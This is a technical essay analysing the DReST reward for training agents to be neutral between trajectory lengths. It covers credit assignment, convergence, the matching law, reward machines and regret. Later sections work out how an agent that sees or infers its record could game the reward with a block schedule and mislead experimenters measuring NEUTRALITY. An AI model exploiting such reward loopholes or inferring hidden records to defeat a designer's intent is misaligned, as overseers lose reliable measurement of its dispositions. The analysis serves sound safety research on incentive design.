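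Without the normalizing term, waiting has no value. The first short run earns 1 whenever it happens, the second earns λ, the third earns λ², and so on. If the agent chooses a length K times in the series, the total reward from that length is

1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(K − 1) = (1 − λ^K)/(1 − λ)

The order of the choices doesn't matter, and each further run of the same length adds less than the one before. This leads to a short proof that even odds are best. For an agent that chooses a length with probability p in each of n episodes, the expected total from that length is

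(1 − (1 − (1 − λ)p)^n)/(1 − λ)

For any series of two or more episodes, this is a strictly concave function of p, so each increase in p adds less than the last. Whenever two lengths have different probabilities, moving some probability from the more likely one to the less likely one raises the total. Only a policy that gives every length the same probability can't be improved this way. This argument works for any number of lengths and any λ between 0 and 1. The argument about USEFULNESS still holds because the multiplier is still positive. The theorem is therefore true without the normalizing term.

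The differences in return are modest, however. With 64 episodes and λ = 0.9, an agent earns 19.2 with even odds, 18.5 with 70/30 odds, and 10.0 if it always chooses long.

Without the term, rewards fade over the series, which the term was meant to prevent. With λ = 0.9, an agent with even odds earns an average of 1 in the first episode, 0.20 in the thirty-second and 0.04 in the sixty-fourth. Half of its total for the series comes from the first 13 episodes. Later episodes take just as long to run but teach the agent little about varying its run length or collecting coins.

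Shorter series would limit the fading, but they make the reward less tolerant of errors in m. In the earlier example of a poor estimate, a long run earns three times as much as a short one before the multiplier. Without the normalizing term and with λ = 0.9, the best policy then chooses long runs 58 percent of the time in a series of 64 episodes, 67 percent in a series of 32, and 85 percent in a series of 16.

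Another possibility is to stop the fading by adding something to the multiplier instead of scaling it up. For two lengths, the multiplier could be

λ^N + 1 − (1 − (1 − λ)/2)^(i − 1)

An agent with even odds would then earn an average of exactly 1 in every episode. No multiplier could reach 2, so training would avoid the very large rewards that disrupt it. When m is exact, the added amount is the same for every policy that collects everything available, so even odds would still be best in every series of two or more episodes.

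But this version would lose most of DReST's tolerance of errors in m. The added amount doesn't shrink when the agent repeats a choice, so an overvalued length continues to earn a high reward however often the agent chooses it. If long runs earned three times as much reward as short ones before the multiplier, the best policy over 64 episodes with λ = 0.9 would always choose long runs.

A designer could also leave the reward as it is and keep (n + 1)(1 − λ) well below 6, as Cullen and colleagues did with their maze agents. At 32 episodes and λ = 0.9, choosing at 50/50 odds yields about 1.6 percent more reward than choosing at 60/40 odds and 7 percent more than at 70/30 odds. So the incentive to move from 60/40 to 50/50 is weak, even where the theorem's conclusion holds.

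## Credit assignment and convergence theory

The agents that Thornley and colleagues trained settled near a 50/50 split, although a 68/32 split would have earned the most reward. The average update under each kind of credit can explain why. Calculations below without a named source follow from the DReST formula and do not appear in the DReST papers.

### The average update under within-episode credit

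Suppose an agent's policy has one parameter, θ, and the agent chooses a long run with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which increases with θ. After each episode, REINFORCE changes θ by the product of the learning rate, the return, and the derivative of the log-probability of the agent's choice with respect to θ. That derivative is 1 − p after a long run and −p after a short one.

Under within-episode credit, the return is just the reward from that episode. Let L be the average reward for a long run at this point in the series, and S the average reward for a short run. The average change in θ is then proportional to

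p(1 − p)L − (1 − p)pS = p(1 − p)(L − S)

So long becomes more likely if long runs currently earn more than short ones, and less likely if they earn less. For an agent that collects everything available, the averages in episode i are

L = λ^(−(i − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − λ)p)^(i − 1)

S = λ^(−(i − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − λ)(1 − p))^(i − 1)

L and S differ only in that L contains p where S contains 1 − p. In the first episode, both lengths earn the same reward. From the second episode on, each length earns less the more often the agent chooses it, and the less-used length earns more. The average update therefore pushes toward the less-used length and balances only when the agent chooses both equally often. This holds for every λ between 0 and 1 and every series of two or more episodes.

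For example, suppose an agent chooses long 70 percent of the time, λ is 0.9, and the series has reached episode 32. The normalizing factor is 0.9^(−15.5), or about 5.12. The average reward is 5.12 × 0.93^31 = 0.54 for a long run and 5.12 × 0.97^31 = 1.99 for a short run. The average update is proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.54 − 1.99) = −0.30, so the agent becomes less likely to choose long.

The update is also zero when p is 0 or 1, because the agent never tries the other length. An agent can't stay near these points for long, since even a small chance of choosing the other length will grow. But this growth is slow at first, so exploration helps. Thornley and colleagues made their agents move at random half the time at the start of training, then reduced this share to 0.1 percent.

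With more than two lengths, the reward for each still depends on its own probability in the same way. For each length, we can plot the average reward against the probability of choosing that length, and measure the area under the curve from zero to the current probability. The average update always increases the sum of these areas. Because every curve slopes downward, the sum has a single peak, where all the lengths are equally likely. A within-episode learner therefore increases this sum on average, but the sum is not its return. A neural network does the same, although it can also get stuck where no small change to its weights would increase the sum.

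### What whole-series credit adds

With whole-series credit, the average update follows the slope of the return for the entire series.

An agent that chooses long 60 percent of the time in series of 64 episodes, with λ = 0.9, earns a return of about 67. If it raises the probability of long by one percentage point in every episode, it loses about 0.47 because it more often picks the length that currently earns less. But it gains about 0.53 because the record now contains fewer short runs, which makes each remaining short run worth more. Within-episode credit includes only the loss, so it pushes the agent back toward 50/50. Whole-series credit includes both effects, and the net gain of 0.06 moves the agent toward 68/32.

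Choosing long and short with equal probability is a stationary point for a whole-series learner too, because swapping long and short leaves the return unchanged. At these settings, though, it is a shallow local minimum between two maxima, so small departures tend to grow.

In a series of 32 episodes, the same one-point change loses 0.11 and gains less than 0.01, so a learner settles at the same odds under both kinds of credit. A learner that counted only a fixed fraction of each choice's later effects would still settle at even odds in the 64-episode series if that fraction were below about 85 percent, or below about 30 percent in a series of 128 episodes.

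The two kinds of credit differ much more when one length is worth more than the other before the multiplier is applied. This happens if the designer misjudges m, the most an agent can collect in a run of a given length. The table shows how often an agent ends up choosing the long run after training on 64-episode series with λ = 0.9.

| Value of a long run relative to a short one | Within-episode credit | Whole-series credit |
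|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 32% or 68% |
| 2 times | 60% | 27% |
| 10 times | 84% | 25% |
| 100 times | 100% | 24% |

A within-episode learner favors the more valuable run length until overuse lowers its reward to that of the other length. If long runs are worth more than about 28 times as much as short ones, no amount of overuse in 64 episodes lowers their reward that far, and the agent always chooses long.

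Whole-series credit instead favors taking long runs rarely, because each one lowers the reward for later ones. When long runs are rare, each carries a large multiplier. With a tenfold difference in value, choosing long runs a quarter of the time earns about 453 per series, compared with about 257 for the policy that within-episode credit leads to.

### How far credit ran in the DReST experiments

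Thornley and colleagues do not state whether the return in their REINFORCE updates stops at the end of an episode. They explain the speed of training by noting that the return in each episode depends on both the run length and the coins collected, which suggests that the return does stop there.

Their results are stronger evidence. In the main maze, the trained agents had an average NEUTRALITY of 0.9945, which corresponds to odds of about 54/46. The 68/32 odds that maximize return over the series would give 0.90.

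Another experiment left out the division by m and varied one coin's value while keeping the other's at 1. NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. If the series again had 64 episodes, then under within-episode credit NEUTRALITY would fall to 0.5 when one coin was worth about 13.5 times as much as the other, and to zero at about 28 times. Under whole-series credit, it would be about 0.8 or higher no matter how much the values differed. Thornley and colleagues' advice to lower λ when m is hard to estimate would also make little sense if NEUTRALITY never fell far.

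Their tests of different series lengths also suggest that the agents did not learn from whole-series credit. Long series and small values of λ reduced USEFULNESS, but the paper mentions no loss of NEUTRALITY. An agent with whole-series credit should have become more lopsided.

For the maze agents that Cullen and colleagues trained, it is less certain whether credit passes between episodes. The team used two common actor-critic methods, PPO and A2C, from the Stable-Baselines3 library, which stops passing credit backward wherever the environment signals that an episode has ended. The paper does not specify whether the maze sends this signal after every episode or only after a whole series. The answer makes little difference to the expected outcome, because with 32 episodes and λ = 0.9, credit within episodes and credit across them both lead to even odds.

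PPO also gave the agents a small bonus for acting randomly, which could by itself have pushed them toward even odds. A2C had no such bonus, yet its agents scored slightly higher on NEUTRALITY in unseen mazes, so the bonus cannot be the main reason for the random choices.

Cullen and colleagues trained the language models with within-episode credit, using an adapted version of REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, here four, and the method compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. The comparison does not include rewards from later episodes.

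Suppose λ is 0.8 and the record holds ten long runs and six short ones. A long run gets a reward of 0.8² = 0.64, and a short one gets 0.8^(−2) = 1.56. Suppose the next four runs are three long and one short, all rewarded against this record. Each run's score is its reward minus the average reward of the other three, so the short run scores 1.56 − 0.64 = 0.92 and each long run scores −0.31. The update makes short runs more likely without accounting for how another short run would change the record. At these settings, whole-series credit would have favored odds of about 70/30. The newer experiments on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also used an adapted version of this method.

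A designer can directly control how far credit extends across episodes. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) describes agents trained on blocks of episodes with two discount factors, one for each step and another for each boundary between episodes. Setting the boundary factor to zero would confine credit to a single episode, and raising it would extend credit further into the block. A separate setting controls how much of the recent past the agent can read, so an experimenter can change the agent's memory without changing how far credit extends.

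Adding a boundary factor to DReST would test the theory clearly. If one run length were worth ten times as much as the other, raising the factor from zero to one should reduce the agent's use of the more valuable length from 84 percent to 25 percent.

### Stable policies and optimal policies

Researchers have studied the same gap in problems where using a policy changes the environment it operates in. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) calls a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces. A policy is performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more when each is evaluated in the environment it produces.

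DReST fits this description if the average rewards for long and short runs count as the environment. In series of 64 episodes, the policy with the highest return chooses long 68 percent of the time. Under that policy, long runs earn an average of 0.60 and short runs earn 2.02. If those averages were fixed, the agent would do best by always choosing short, so the policy isn't stable. At even odds, both lengths earn an average of 1.05, and no other policy would do better against those rewards. At any other odds, one length earns more, so choosing each length half the time is the only stable policy, for every λ and every series of two or more episodes.

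A learner can fail to reach a stable policy if it reacts too strongly to the current rewards. Suppose a designer measures the average rewards produced by a 70/30 agent and replaces that agent with the best policy for those rewards. The new agent always chooses short. Its choices make long runs more valuable, so the next replacement always chooses long, and the policies alternate forever. Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the designer adds a strong enough regularizing term, which makes the best policy change gradually as the environment changes. Plain REINFORCE has no such term, but a small learning rate has a similar effect.

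More recent work targets the optimal policy instead. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) add the policy's effect on its own environment to the gradient and prove that their method converges to performatively optimal policies. This is an improvement if the reward measures what the designer wants. But with DReST at 64 episodes, the method would replace even odds with lopsided ones. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, DReST contains an incentive to be lopsided that stays hidden when credit is assigned within episodes and is revealed when credit is assigned across the whole series.

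### Matching and maximizing

Psychologists noticed a similar gap in animals long before. In 1961 Richard Herrnstein described what became known as the matching law, based on experiments with pigeons. Under the general form of the law, an animal divides its choices so that every option it uses yields the same average reward per choice. If an option yields less the more the animal uses it, this division may not maximize total reward.

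Theorists later showed that simple learning rules lead to matching. Loewenstein and Seung (2006) studied rules that adjust connections in the brain according to the covariance between reward and neural activity. Such a rule stops changing behavior, on average, only when the covariance is zero, and they showed that this generally produces matching. The average REINFORCE update has the same form. If we count a long run as 1 and a short run as 0, then p(1 − p)(L − S) is the covariance between the agent's choice and its reward. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *The Actor-Critic Learning Is Behind the Matching Law*, found that actor-critic learning also settles at matching, even in tasks where another policy would earn more.

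Loewenstein, Prelec and Seung (2009), in *Operant Matching as a Nash Equilibrium of an Intertemporal Game*, explain why a learner might earn less reward than it could. They treat one individual as a sequence of selves, each of whom makes a single choice, knows nothing about the current state of the world, and cares only about its own immediate reward. This game has an equilibrium that satisfies the matching law. At this equilibrium, no self can gain by changing its choice probabilities alone, but all of them might do better if they changed together, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

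A memoryless agent with within-episode credit meets both of their conditions. In a DReST series of 128 episodes with λ = 0.9, the matching policy earns only about a quarter as much reward as a 90/10 policy. Economists would normally regard this as a harmful failure to coordinate, but in DReST the failure keeps the agent's choices even.

Matching equalizes the rewards from the options, which doesn't necessarily equalize how often the agent chooses them. Under DReST, the agent chooses long and short runs with equal probability only when both would give the same reward if chosen equally often.

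### What policy-gradient theory guarantees

Kar and colleagues extend policy gradient theory to history-dependent rewards. Their central theorem gives the gradient of the expected return, crediting each choice with all the reward that follows it. For a complete DReST series, this is whole-series credit.

They also prove that learning converges if rewards are bounded and the policy's log-probabilities change smoothly with its parameters. The average squared size of the gradient over K updates shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K. The learner therefore approaches policies where a small change has almost no effect on the return. These can be local minima of the return as well as local maxima.

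This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for DReST. Because long and short are symmetric, choosing between them with even odds always satisfies it, even when lopsided policies on either side earn more reward. Kar and colleagues leave open when learning from history-dependent rewards will find the best policy overall. Their theorem also doesn't cover credit assignment within an episode, which follows the slope of a different quantity.

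Their bound also reflects the difficulty of assigning credit over a whole series. With the other constants fixed, its main term grows as the number of steps to the power 3.5, so treating 64 episodes as one long task makes that term about two million times larger. This is a worst-case bound, not a forecast of training time, but the difficulty is real because a choice near the start of a series receives credit for dozens of later rewards, most of which depend mainly on other choices.

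Their own algorithm would be a poor fit for DReST. It trains an agent to summarize its history internally, keeping whatever information helps it earn reward. In a DReST series, the most useful information is the count of earlier run lengths, which the designer needs to hide from the agent.

### Sources of oscillation

The convergence argument assumes that the policy stays fixed during each series. This is nearly true of Cullen and colleagues' maze agents, which took 8,192 steps in each copy of the environment between updates, or about 51 complete series if an episode lasts five steps. Their first language model, by contrast, received eight updates during every 32-episode series.

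When the weights change partway through a series, they carry information about the record of earlier runs, even if the agent can't see that record. After many long runs, the updates make further long runs less likely for the rest of the series. The agent's behavior therefore depends on its history during training, but this dependence disappears once learning stops.

A simple model shows how this can lead to oscillation. Let D be the number of long runs so far minus the number of short runs. In the next episode, L − S equals λ^(D/2) − λ^(−D/2), so a positive D pushes the policy toward short runs. But a policy that began by favoring long runs will still have a positive D when it reaches even odds, so the push continues and the policy overshoots.

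If the agent updates after every episode, small departures from even odds behave like the swings of a frictionless pendulum. With a learning rate of η (eta), one full swing takes

4π / √(η × ½ ln(1/λ)) episodes.

Thornley and colleagues reduced their learning rate from 0.25 to 0.01 during training. With λ = 0.9, those rates give swings of about 110 and 550 episodes in this model. Their agents had more parameters, so the figures are only a rough guide.

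Wiping the record at the end of a series resets D to zero and stops the push. In a 64-episode series at the higher learning rate, the reset comes too late to prevent overshooting. The policy passes even odds after about 27 episodes and ends with an imbalance 86 percent as large as the original, in the opposite direction. At the lower rate, the series ends before the policy can overshoot, with about a quarter of the imbalance gone. The policy therefore settles more easily with a lower learning rate or a series that is short relative to the length of the swing.

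Oscillation can also mislead experimenters. An agent that swings between 80/20 and 20/80 might choose long and short equally often over all of training, but its NEUTRALITY at either extreme is only 0.72. Experimenters can measure NEUTRALITY better by freezing the weights and reading the probabilities directly, as Cullen and colleagues did in their newer language-model experiments.

#### Critics that lag behind

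A critic can cause oscillation in another way. As the agent chooses long more often, the reward for long falls, but updates that rely on the critic keep favoring long until the critic's estimate catches up. The push toward random choice that Thornley and colleagues expected can therefore arrive too late, which would produce the instability that Cullen and colleagues feared.

In a simplified model where the policy responds only to the critic's estimates, the policy overshoots if it would return to even odds at more than a quarter of the speed at which the critic learns. The resulting swings die out, unlike the pendulum-like ones. The published settings also limited the problem. The A2C agents used the critic only as a baseline within each stretch of experience, so a lagging estimate added noise without favoring either length. The PPO agents relied somewhat more on the critic, but still mostly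 on the rewards they received.

A better-informed critic might help. Kar and colleagues point out that nobody knows an efficient way to estimate values for histories in general, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. DReST needs much less information. With two lengths, the multipliers depend only on the episode number and the number of long runs so far, which gives 2,080 combinations in a 64-episode series. A designer could show both numbers to the critic and hide them from the policy. If the critic served only as a baseline, this would reduce noise without changing the average update.

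#### Very large multipliers

The size of an update is proportional to the reward, so a single choice with a multiplier of 28, like the short run after 63 long ones in the earlier example, can change the policy a lot. PPO limits how much each update can change an action's probability, but plain REINFORCE doesn't.

Capping the multiplier reduces these jumps. Under within-episode credit, a cap also leaves the resting point at even odds, because it treats both lengths alike and an overused length still earns less. Whole-series credit doesn't guarantee this, since a lopsided policy can still earn more under a cap.

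### Why standard value-based methods don't work

An agent that picks actions by their estimated value, as in Q-learning, can't keep choosing long and short with equal probability. Apart from occasional exploration, the agent always chooses long while long has the higher estimate. Eventually the falling multiplier lowers that estimate, and the agent switches to always choosing short. Its choices might balance over many episodes, but its NEUTRALITY in each episode is close to zero.

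One possible remedy is to turn the estimates into probabilities with softmax, a common formula with an adjustable setting called temperature, so that actions with similar values are about equally likely. Thornley and colleagues object that a DReST agent should choose randomly between run lengths but never collect a worse coin when it could collect a better one. Accurate estimates for the two coins differ by a finite amount, so softmax gives the worse coin some probability at any temperature above zero.

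For example, suppose the best coin in a run earns 1 and another earns 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the agent picks the better coin only 62 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, it picks the better coin 99.3 percent of the time, but its choice of run length becomes sensitive to small errors in its value estimates. If it overestimates the value of a long run by 0.1, it chooses long 73 percent of the time. Policy-gradient methods avoid this conflict because they can adjust the two choices separately. They can keep the run length random while the probability of taking the worse coin falls toward zero.

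## Theory of agents that can see or infer their history

DReST makes random choice worthwhile only for an agent that can't tell how often it has chosen each run length, because an agent that knows this can plan its choices across the whole series. Calculations without a named source follow from the DReST formula.

### Writing the record as a machine

A reward machine is a finite-state device that tracks the past events on which a reward depends. The maze reward, for example, gives two points for a run length that differs from the last one and one point for a repeat. Its machine has three states: "no runs yet", "last run long" and "last run short". After each run, the machine moves to the state for that run's length. The reward depends on the machine's state before the run and the length the agent chose.

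Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give the formal definition. A reward machine has five parts:

- U, a finite set of states;
- u₀, the state in which the machine starts;
- F, a set of terminal states, where the machine stops;
- δᵤ, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the events that have just happened;
- δᵣ, a rule that assigns a reward function to each state.

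In the running example, a robot earns a point for delivering coffee to an office, and the reward machine's state records whether the robot has picked up the coffee. The algorithms reset the machine to its initial state, u₀, at the start of every episode. A machine for DReST has to carry its state from one episode to the next and reset to u₀ only when a new series begins.

With two run lengths, the machine needs to remember only one number. Let D be the number of long runs so far minus the number of short runs. By the start of episode i, the agent has chosen long (i − 1 + D)/2 times. The DReST exponent for a long run is this count minus (i − 1)/2, which leaves D/2. For a short run it is −D/2. If we treat each run as a single step, the machine for a 64-episode series is:

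- U: the whole numbers from −64 to 64;
- u₀: 0;
- F: empty, because the designer resets the machine at the end of the series;
- δᵤ: add 1 to D after a long run and subtract 1 after a short run;
- δᵣ: pay λ^(D/2) × (c/m) for a long run and λ^(−D/2) × (c/m) for a short run.

### Why the agent no longer needs to choose at random

Now suppose the agent can see D as well as the maze. The reward and the next value of D depend only on the current D and on what the agent does in this run, so the reward is Markov again. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the same holds for every reward machine. The task is equivalent to an ordinary Markov decision process in which each state pairs an environment state with a machine state. Any policy that reads both earns the same return in either version.

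The usual guarantees for learning methods therefore hold again. Q-learning could not settle on a random choice for a memoryless agent, but here it converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every pair.

When the series has a fixed length, the best choice at a given D depends on how many episodes are left, so the agent needs to know the episode number as well as D. In what follows, an agent that sees the record sees both.

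For such an agent, random choice can never be the only optimal policy. Suppose the agent flips a coin at some value of D in some episode. Its expected return from that point is the average of the returns from choosing long and choosing short. If those returns differ, the better choice beats the coin flip, and if they are equal, either choice does as well as the flip. Replacing each coin flip with a choice that is at least as good, from the last episode back to the first, produces a policy with no randomness that earns at least as much as the original.

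The argument doesn't apply to a memoryless agent, because it can't change its choice in one episode alone.

### What an agent that sees the record would do

The answer depends on how far credit extends. If each episode's reward is credited only to actions in that episode, the agent learns to pick whichever length earns more reward now, which is always the less-used one. It therefore alternates between the lengths, earning 1 and then 1.054 as in the earlier six-episode example, so 64 episodes earn 32 × 2.054 = 65.7. This is slightly less than the average of 66.9 for a memoryless agent that flips a coin. With λ = 0.9, alternating earns more than coin-flipping in series of 2 to 38 episodes, but not in longer ones.

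The alternating agent may still make some random choices. Whenever D is 0, both lengths earn the same reward, so the agent could pick a length at random in every odd-numbered episode and then choose the other length in the next one.

With whole-series credit, the agent can do much better by building up an imbalance and then cashing it in. The best schedule for 64 episodes is to take one length 51 times in a row and then the other 13 times. Suppose it starts with long runs. They pay less and less, from 1 for the first to 0.07 for the fifty-first, and add up to

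(1 − 0.9^(51/2)) / (1 − 0.9^(1/2)) = 18.2

By then D is 51, and the first short run pays 0.9^(−51/2), or 14.7. Each short run lowers D by 1, so the next pays 13.9, and the thirteenth pays 7.8. The short runs add up to

14.7 × (1 − 0.9^(13/2)) / (1 − 0.9^(1/2)) = 141.9

The total is about 160. The same method gives the best schedule for the other published settings.

| Setting | Coin flip, on average | Always the less-used length | Best schedule |
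|---|---|---|---|
| 32 episodes, λ = 0.9 | 32.7 | 32.9 | 39.0 (21 of one length, then 11 of the other) |
| 32 episodes, λ = 0.8 | 35.3 | 33.9 | 93.0 (26, then 6) |
| 64 episodes, λ = 0.9 | 66.9 | 65.7 | 160.0 (51, then 13) |

The shorter series that Cullen and colleagues used for their maze agents would therefore also limit the damage if an agent could see its history. It could gain 19 percent over an agent that chose by coin flip, compared with about 140 percent at Thornley and colleagues' settings.

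An agent on the best schedule collects every available coin, so its USEFULNESS is 1. Its NEUTRALITY is 0 because it reliably picks one length in each episode, except possibly the first, where the two lengths are equally good. An experimenter who only counted its choices over the series would find a split of 51 to 13 and wrongly report a NEUTRALITY of 0.73. This is gaming in the sense defined earlier.

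A cap on the multiplier reduces the gain but doesn't remove it. With Thornley and colleagues' cap of 5, an agent could choose long 41 times and then short 23 times, and earn about 117.

### Why the best schedule has two blocks

Swapping neighboring choices shows why no other order can be better. Take two consecutive episodes in which the agent makes one choice of each length, and let D be the difference just before them. The difference after both episodes is the same in either order, so swapping the choices changes only the rewards in those two episodes.

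- Long then short earns λ^(D/2) + λ^(−(D + 1)/2).
- Short then long earns λ^(−D/2) + λ^((D − 1)/2).

The first minus the second is

(λ^(−1/2) − 1) × (λ^(−D/2) − λ^(D/2))

This is positive whenever D is positive. If long is already ahead, the agent gains by taking the long run first and saving the short run for later, when its reward will be higher.

In any schedule, whenever D returns to 0, exchanging "long" and "short" in every later episode leaves the rewards unchanged, because the reward treats the two lengths alike. We can therefore rewrite the schedule so that D never goes below 0. In the rewritten schedule, any short run just before a long run must start with D at 1 or more, so swapping the two increases the total. Repeating these swaps moves all the long runs to the front. Up to exchanging the names, the best schedule must therefore be a block of long runs followed by a block of short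 runs that is no larger. A 64-episode series has 33 such schedules, and the one with the highest total has 51 long runs followed by 13 short ones.

By the same argument, alternating is the worst way to divide a series evenly between long and short runs, since it keeps D as close to 0 as possible. Taking 32 long runs and then 32 short ones earns about 102, while alternating the same number of each earns 65.7.

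However, the first steps away from alternation gain very little. Changing long, short, long, short into long, long, short, short adds less than 0.006 to the total when λ = 0.9, while a similar swap at D = 20 adds 0.14. A learner that improves its policy by small changes would at first gain almost nothing from building an imbalance, so it might take a long time to find the best schedule.

### The same agent without the normalizing term

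Removing the term (i − 1)/k from the exponent takes away nearly all of this incentive. The order of the choices then doesn't matter, and any schedule with 32 runs of each length is optimal. With λ = 0.9, such a schedule earns

2 × (1 − 0.9^32) / (1 − 0.9) = 19.31

A coin-flipper earns 19.25 on average, which is 0.06, or about 0.3 percent, less than a perfect tracker, because its counts are sometimes uneven. The gap is the same in the version that adds an amount to the multiplier instead of scaling it up, since the added amount doesn't depend on what the agent chose. In that version, a coin-flipper earns 64 and a perfect tracker earns 64.06.

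Even then, random choice is not optimal for an agent that sees the record, but an agent that learns to flip coins would gain very little by also learning to track the record. The normalizing term therefore has a second drawback. Besides making uneven odds profitable for a memoryless agent in a long series, it makes a leak of the record far more profitable to exploit.

### Inferring a record that the designer hides

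Hiding the counts may not be enough if the agent remembers its rewards. Suppose λ is 0.9, and the agent takes a long run, collects everything and earns 0.81. The multiplier is 0.9^(D/2), and 0.81 is 0.9², so D was 4 and is now 5. The agent can work out this difference from a single remembered reward and the length of the run that earned it. If it remembers the reward but not the length, it knows that one length is five runs ahead but not which one.

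The maze agents in both DReST papers had no input containing the previous reward, so they could not use it to infer their history. Any agent that receives its past rewards as it acts could do so.

This calculation assumes that the agent knows the formula. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, study agents that start without a reward machine and build one from experience. They call a machine perfect if its state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the full history would. A perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs about what it can't see. An optimal policy that uses a perfect machine's state is also optimal for the original task.

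The main example has a button that makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms. The agent can see only the room it is in and earns a point for eating the cookie. The smallest machine that reproduces these rewards has a single state, since eating a cookie always earns a point, but it doesn't help the agent remember where the cookie might be. The method therefore searches for the machine that best predicts what the agent will observe next. In tests on three tasks of this kind, agents that learned a machine clearly outperformed several deep learning methods that used recurrent networks as memory.

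In the cookie task, the reward rule is simple and the hidden fact is in the environment. Under DReST, by contrast, each new maze looks the same as the last, so only the rewards carry information about the record. A search for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards fails in the cookie task but would lead to the count under DReST. The prediction method could also work if the designer let the agent treat its reward as part of its observations, which is always possible according to the paper.

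The method has an optional step that saves computation by deleting events that repeat the previous one from the agent's history, on the assumption that they add no information. This step would prevent the method from working under DReST, because the agent needs to count repeats.

Noise in the rewards also makes a record harder to infer. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, point out that with noisy rewards, earlier methods either find no machine that fits or learn a huge one that also models the noise. Their method guesses a machine, acts on the guess, and revises it whenever a reward falls too far from the predicted value. It converges to an optimal policy if the agent knows a bound on the noise and noise of that size never hides a real difference between average rewards.

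DReST can break that last condition. Suppose a grader gives every run a score that varies unpredictably between 0.9 and 1. For a short run after 63 long ones, the multiplier is 27.6, so the reward can vary by 2.8 points. An agent that assumes this much noise everywhere can't distinguish a multiplier of 1 from one of 0.95, so it can't tell whether the record is balanced or off by one run. The guarantee then no longer holds, although another method might still succeed by averaging over many series. In the mazes, the noise would hide little from an agent that sees which coins it collected, because the agent can adjust for their value.

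### What a longer record costs the learner

A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can't count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of counting visits to a location, which no reward machine can express. A reward machine can express DReST only because the series has a fixed length. In a series of 64 episodes, D can take 127 values at the start of an episode. Without the normalizing term, the reward depends on the counts themselves, not just their difference, which raises the number of states to 2,080.

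*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to the finite machine. A counter can't go below zero, and the machine can test only whether each counter is zero. This is enough for the earlier tally scheme, where the reward depends only on which length is ahead. One counter holds the size of the lead and the machine's state records which length is ahead, so the series can be as long as the designer likes. DReST would require more, because its reward depends on the size of the lead.

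A larger machine also gives the agent more to learn. If the agent treats every pair of maze situation and machine state as unrelated to the others, it has to relearn how to move around the maze for each value of D. The method in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) avoids this by learning the environment and the machine separately.

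Suppose a maze has 100 situations and 4 actions, the machine has 129 states, and the agent needs 100 visits to learn what an action does in a situation. Learning about every combination of situation, machine state and action separately takes 100 × 129 × 4 × 100 visits, or about 5.2 million. Learning the maze once takes 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000. If the machine's moves involve no chance, one observation of each is enough, so learning the machine adds at most 100 × 129 = 12,900. In their experiments, this separation cut the experience required by a factor of ten to a hundred compared with standard methods.

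An agent that knows the reward rule can learn from even fewer runs. After each run, it can calculate the reward it would have received at every other value of D and learn from those results too. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy when it learns this way. A long record is therefore a poor defense against an agent that can see the record and knows how the reward depends on it.

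These savings come from the structure of the machine. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) obtain similar savings in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, even when the machine's transitions between states are random. They note that no method can guarantee a nearly optimal policy from a reasonable amount of experience if rewards and events can depend arbitrarily on the past.

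### Regret when the record depends on the learner

Regret, the usual measure of how well a learner does while it is still learning, is the reward some alternative would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. When rewards depend on past choices, the alternative's reward can be calculated in two ways. Traditional regret changes only the current choice and keeps the learner's past choices. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines policy regret, which replaces the past choices with the alternative's as well.

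The two measures can differ enormously. Suppose an agent always chooses long in a 64-episode DReST series with λ = 0.9. It earns 18.8.

| Alternative | Reward of the alternative | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always short, judged against the agent's record of long runs | 520 | 501 |
| Always short, from the start | 18.8 | 0 |
| The best schedule | 160 | 141 |

No agent could earn the first alternative's reward of 520, which is over three times the achievable maximum. That figure is calculated as if short runs kept their high multipliers however often the agent took them. The second alternative is achievable but poor. Only the third shows how much the agent could have gained.

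Arora and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the entire past, no learner can guarantee that its policy regret will grow more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, if every reward depends on the agent's first choice, an agent that chooses wrong loses in every later round and can't try again. DReST avoids this problem by clearing the record after each series, so the agent can start the next series differently.

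Learning is possible if the rewards depend only on a limited number of recent choices, and Arora and colleagues give a general way to adapt ordinary methods to this case. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) explains that the learner groups its choices into batches longer than the number of recent choices that affect the reward. If it repeats one option throughout a batch, most of the batch's rewards reflect that option alone, so the learner can treat the batch as a single trial.

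This is a weak guarantee for a reward that discourages repetition, because it only ensures that the learner will eventually do about as well as the best single option. Malik, Li and Singh (2022), in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, give an example with two options, where the loss is 0 when the agent switches and 1 when it repeats itself. Always choosing the same option has no regret compared with always choosing the other, but it incurs a loss in every round after the first, while alternating incurs none. Apart from the scale, this example is the same as the maze reward that depends only on the last choice.

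Malik and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the best possible sequence of choices. Matching that sequence can be impractical even when the reward depends on only a short history. For example, the learner might be rewarded only after making one secret sequence of m − 1 choices, like the code to a combination lock. With two options per choice, the number of attempts needed to find the secret sequence doubles with each extra choice.

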